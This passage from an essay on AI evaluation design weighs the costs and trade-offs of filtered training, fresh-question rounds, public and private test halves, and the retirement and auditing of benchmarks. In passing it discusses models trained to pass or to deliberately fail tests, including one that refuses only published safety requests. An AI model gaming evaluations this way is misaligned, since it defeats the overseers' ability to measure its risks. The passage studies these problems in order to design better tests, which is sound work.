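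The developer would also pay the whole $2.3 billion, while most of the damage from a bad release would fall on other people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The extra runs would have taken more than a third of that. Anthropic also told investors that its customers want more computing than it can supply, so repeating a run would mean turning customers away or postponing research.

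Developers would probably accept isolated testing more readily than discarding models. Google has already agreed to isolated testing, and the trials cost very little compared with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. That is one commentator's reading of a document written for investors. If it is right, even a developer that talks a great deal about safety would probably refuse to discard models on its own, so the rule would have to bind its competitors too.

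### A test of a momentous claim

The consciousness tests that Schneider and Turner or Rivelli imagined would require training a model on text that contains nothing about consciousness. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run a thousandth the size of Grok 4's would cost about half a million dollars, and checking the text might well cost more. Nobody knows whether a model that small could hold the conversation the tests require. A full-sized model would cost as much as Grok 4, and the developer would have no product to sell.

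The money would therefore have to come from a foundation, a university or a government, preferably one with no stake in the answer. A developer would probably find the terms easier to accept than in a safety test, because it would not lose a product if the funder kept the weights.

Here the strict version of the safeguards looks justified. The examiner has only a few ideas to ask about, so a single leak can permanently spoil the test. Training five small models on separately filtered texts would bring the total computing cost to about $2.5 million and give much better evidence than repeated trials of one model. Deletion is the exception, at least after a pass. Quarantining the model would be better, because its weights would be the main evidence for an extraordinary claim, and if the claim were true, deleting them might wrong the model.

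### New questions for every round

Much of this expense goes on protecting questions that evaluators want to reuse. Sculley and colleagues propose giving up on reuse and treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. They suggest that evaluators keep the procedure fixed but change the questions, and test all the models at once so that none has an advantage. All but one of them work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

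Some competitions use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on programming problems that people reported in the meantime. The models cannot have trained on those problems, so the organisers have nothing to keep secret while they wait. The AI Mathematical Olympiad instead commissioned new problems from an international team of mathematicians.

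New material can still leak. In a Kaggle contest to find simulated alien signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers processed the files in label order and forgot to reset the timestamps, so entrants could read the answers off the file dates. In another contest, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data.

New questions cost each entrant less when more entrants share the bill. At $100 per question (again an illustration), a set of 500 costs $50,000, or $167 per entry on a leaderboard with 300 entries. A single developer would pay the full amount, which is still trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model.

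Scores from different rounds are harder to compare when each round uses fresh questions. If one model scores 70% in March and another scores 75% in June, the June questions may have been easier. The organisers can check by running the March model on the June questions, but only if somebody kept its weights. Using fresh questions therefore strengthens the case for quarantining old models instead of deleting them.

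Critics also object that a deadline shuts out good late entries. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining the top entries in a Kaggle competition rarely improves much on the best one, which suggests that the teams had already got nearly all they could from the data. Their reply doesn't help someone who wants to compare the winner with a model released the following month.

### Splitting the test in two

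An evaluator can publish part of a test and keep the rest private. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark described by Sculley and colleagues, publishes half of its test. Outsiders can then see what the questions are like and reproduce part of the result. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it.

An evaluator needs about 1,400 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% on the public half to 65% on the private half. The halves must also be equally hard, which is easiest to arrange by splitting the questions at random. The gap between the scores disappears if the private half has leaked too, perhaps through the logs of the developer's own service, because both scores then rise.

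Evaluators can also split a test's tasks into a development set for tuning and a test set for the final measurement. METR recommended this in its 2024 guidelines for measuring what a model could do with moderate extra effort. The evaluators fine-tune the model and improve its tools on the development set, then run the test set. During the final test they may still fix trivial failures, such as a refusal or a crash, because a small change would remove those everywhere. They don't fix failures where the model misunderstands a difficult concept.

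Some failures are less clear-cut, such as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. Hurrying it would help on this task but hurt on others. METR wants evaluators to decide whether to patch such failures while they are still using the development set, so that they can't choose after seeing the score. A third party can check this by reading the transcripts. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the tuning has probably overfitted.

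A development set also gives developers something they can legitimately train on. If the test is for misalignment and both sets have the same blind spots, this carries the risk that MacDermott described.

### Problems that nobody has solved

If a test uses unsolved problems, no one has the answers to leak. This works best where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as in mathematics with proofs that a computer can verify. But most models will score zero, so the results are little help in comparing them. Each problem can also be used only once, since people will want to publish the solution.

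A test of scientific discovery could benefit the most from replacing these safeguards. If the examiners in the Einstein Test asked for a discovery that nobody has made yet, they could use an ordinary model without filtering its training data. But they couldn't be certain that an answer exists, and they might wait years for experiments to confirm the model's answer.

Tests of hacking ability could use real software with no known flaws. If a model found a flaw, that would create a real danger, and the evaluator would have to report the flaw to the software's makers before doing anything else with the result.

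### Retiring a worn-out benchmark

However an evaluator protects a test, it will wear out eventually. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations designed to measure it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, in part or in full:

- **Saturation:** the best models score close to the maximum, so further improvement hardly shows.
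- **Contamination:** models have memorised the material.
- **Statistical bias:** the questions are so unbalanced that a model can do well without the ability. If nearly all the cases in a fault-finding test are normal, always answering "normal" earns a high score.
- **Annotation errors:** too many of the official answers are wrong.
- **Obsolescence:** the task no longer matters, as when a test of reasoning includes unscrambling letters.
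- **Invalid assumptions:** the test simplifies too much, for instance by asking for one fact from a long document when real users need several facts combined.
- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of the words or labels has changed.

Whoever retires a benchmark should publish the reasons, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read the old scores. San Joaquin and colleagues would also let government agencies and industry panels retire benchmarks, with a right of appeal, and suggest the EU's AI Office as one candidate. Outsiders may be needed because developers gain little by abandoning a test on which their models do well, and a benchmark's creators have reputations to protect.

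San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds in their criteria for retiring a test, which they treat as guidance that will develop with experience. Without thresholds, evaluators can easily delay retiring a test. An evaluator could instead commit to a threshold when it launches the test, for example by promising to retire it once the best model scores above 90%, or once scores on the public half are five points higher than on the private half.

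The table sets the alternatives against the three cases, with consciousness as the momentous claim.

| Alternative | Leaderboard | Safety test before release | Test for consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions every round | Good fit: many entrants share the cost | Affordable, but needs a reference model to link the rounds | Little help: new questions lead back to the same few ideas |
| Public and private parts | Exposes entrants that trained on the public part | Can expose a model that refuses only the published requests, though some requests are too dangerous to publish | Unsuitable: the public part gives the ideas away |
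| Development and test sets | Gives entrants feedback without using up the test | Good for measuring abilities, risky for misalignment | Only for practising on models that will never take the real test |
| Unsolved problems | Too hard to rank most entries | Suits hacking, less so harmful advice | No use: nobody could recognise a correct answer |
| Retirement by stated criteria | Needed often | Needed, with an outside body deciding | Each set of questions retires after one use |

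### The case against secret tests

Outsiders cannot rerun a secret test, look for mistakes in it or judge whether it measures what the evaluator claims. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis of MMLU, a public exam covering many academic subjects. The analysis found errors in 6.49% of all questions and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. With that many errors, a gap of two or three points between leading models may mean very little. Anyone could have done this analysis, because the questions are public. Most of FrontierMath is private, so the public had to wait for Epoch AI's own review to find out about the faulty problems.

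Publishing a test doesn't guarantee quick corrections, however. MMLU came out in 2020, but the count of its errors didn't appear until 2024. Competitions may do better, because entrants have a reason to look for flaws. Kaggle's main competitions attract a median of 1,400 forum messages, and Sculley and colleagues report that participants soon find any leaks and tell one another. They can do so even while the final answers stay hidden.

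Sculley and colleagues accept that a test cannot be both fully reproducible and safe from leaks, and they would give up reproducibility. In their view, having many teams attempt the same new task at the same time is itself a kind of replication.

Šprogar instead publishes AGITB, his set of twelve tests for general intelligence, even though he was able to build an unintelligent system that passes it. He considered using secrecy or obfuscation to make the tests harder to exploit, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. Researchers are meant to use AGITB while they build a system, to see which requirement it breaks and why, and they can't do that without reading the tests. Secrecy also wouldn't make the tests foolproof. One requirement is that a system starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, but a test can only compare new copies of the system with each other. If the designer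 had built in some knowledge, every copy would share it, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

His argument is convincing for a test whose main purpose is to reject systems. A system that fails a public test has failed despite every opportunity to prepare, so a failure is stronger evidence than it would be on a hidden test, and a pass is weaker evidence. But in a test for dangerous abilities, the developer may prefer that its model fail, and publishing the questions would make it easier to train the model to do so.

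Evaluators who want to keep a test secret could have a trusted auditor inspect it on everyone else's behalf. The auditor would check the questions, the official answers, the grading program and a sample of transcripts, then publish an opinion. The evaluators could also publish a hash of the questions before the test and release the questions when the test is retired, so that anyone could confirm they hadn't been changed. LiveBench, a benchmark that frequently adds new questions, already withholds only the most recent ones.

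This would catch many errors, but it leaves open who chooses the auditor and who pays. An auditor that depends on the evaluator for work has a reason to be lenient, and one that also works for developers could leak the questions. In specialised fields, the few people able to check the answers may have helped write the test or may work for a company whose model is being tested. If two auditors disagree, the public has no way to tell which is right.

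An auditor would be least able to settle a claim of machine consciousness, because philosophers and scientists would dispute whether any conversation could support such a claim, rather than whether the official answers were correct. They would need to read the conversation to argue about this, so the test should stay secret only until it is over. The examiners could then publish every question and answer without spoiling later tests, which would use models trained on newly filtered text. This material would have to be removed from that text along with everything else on the subject.
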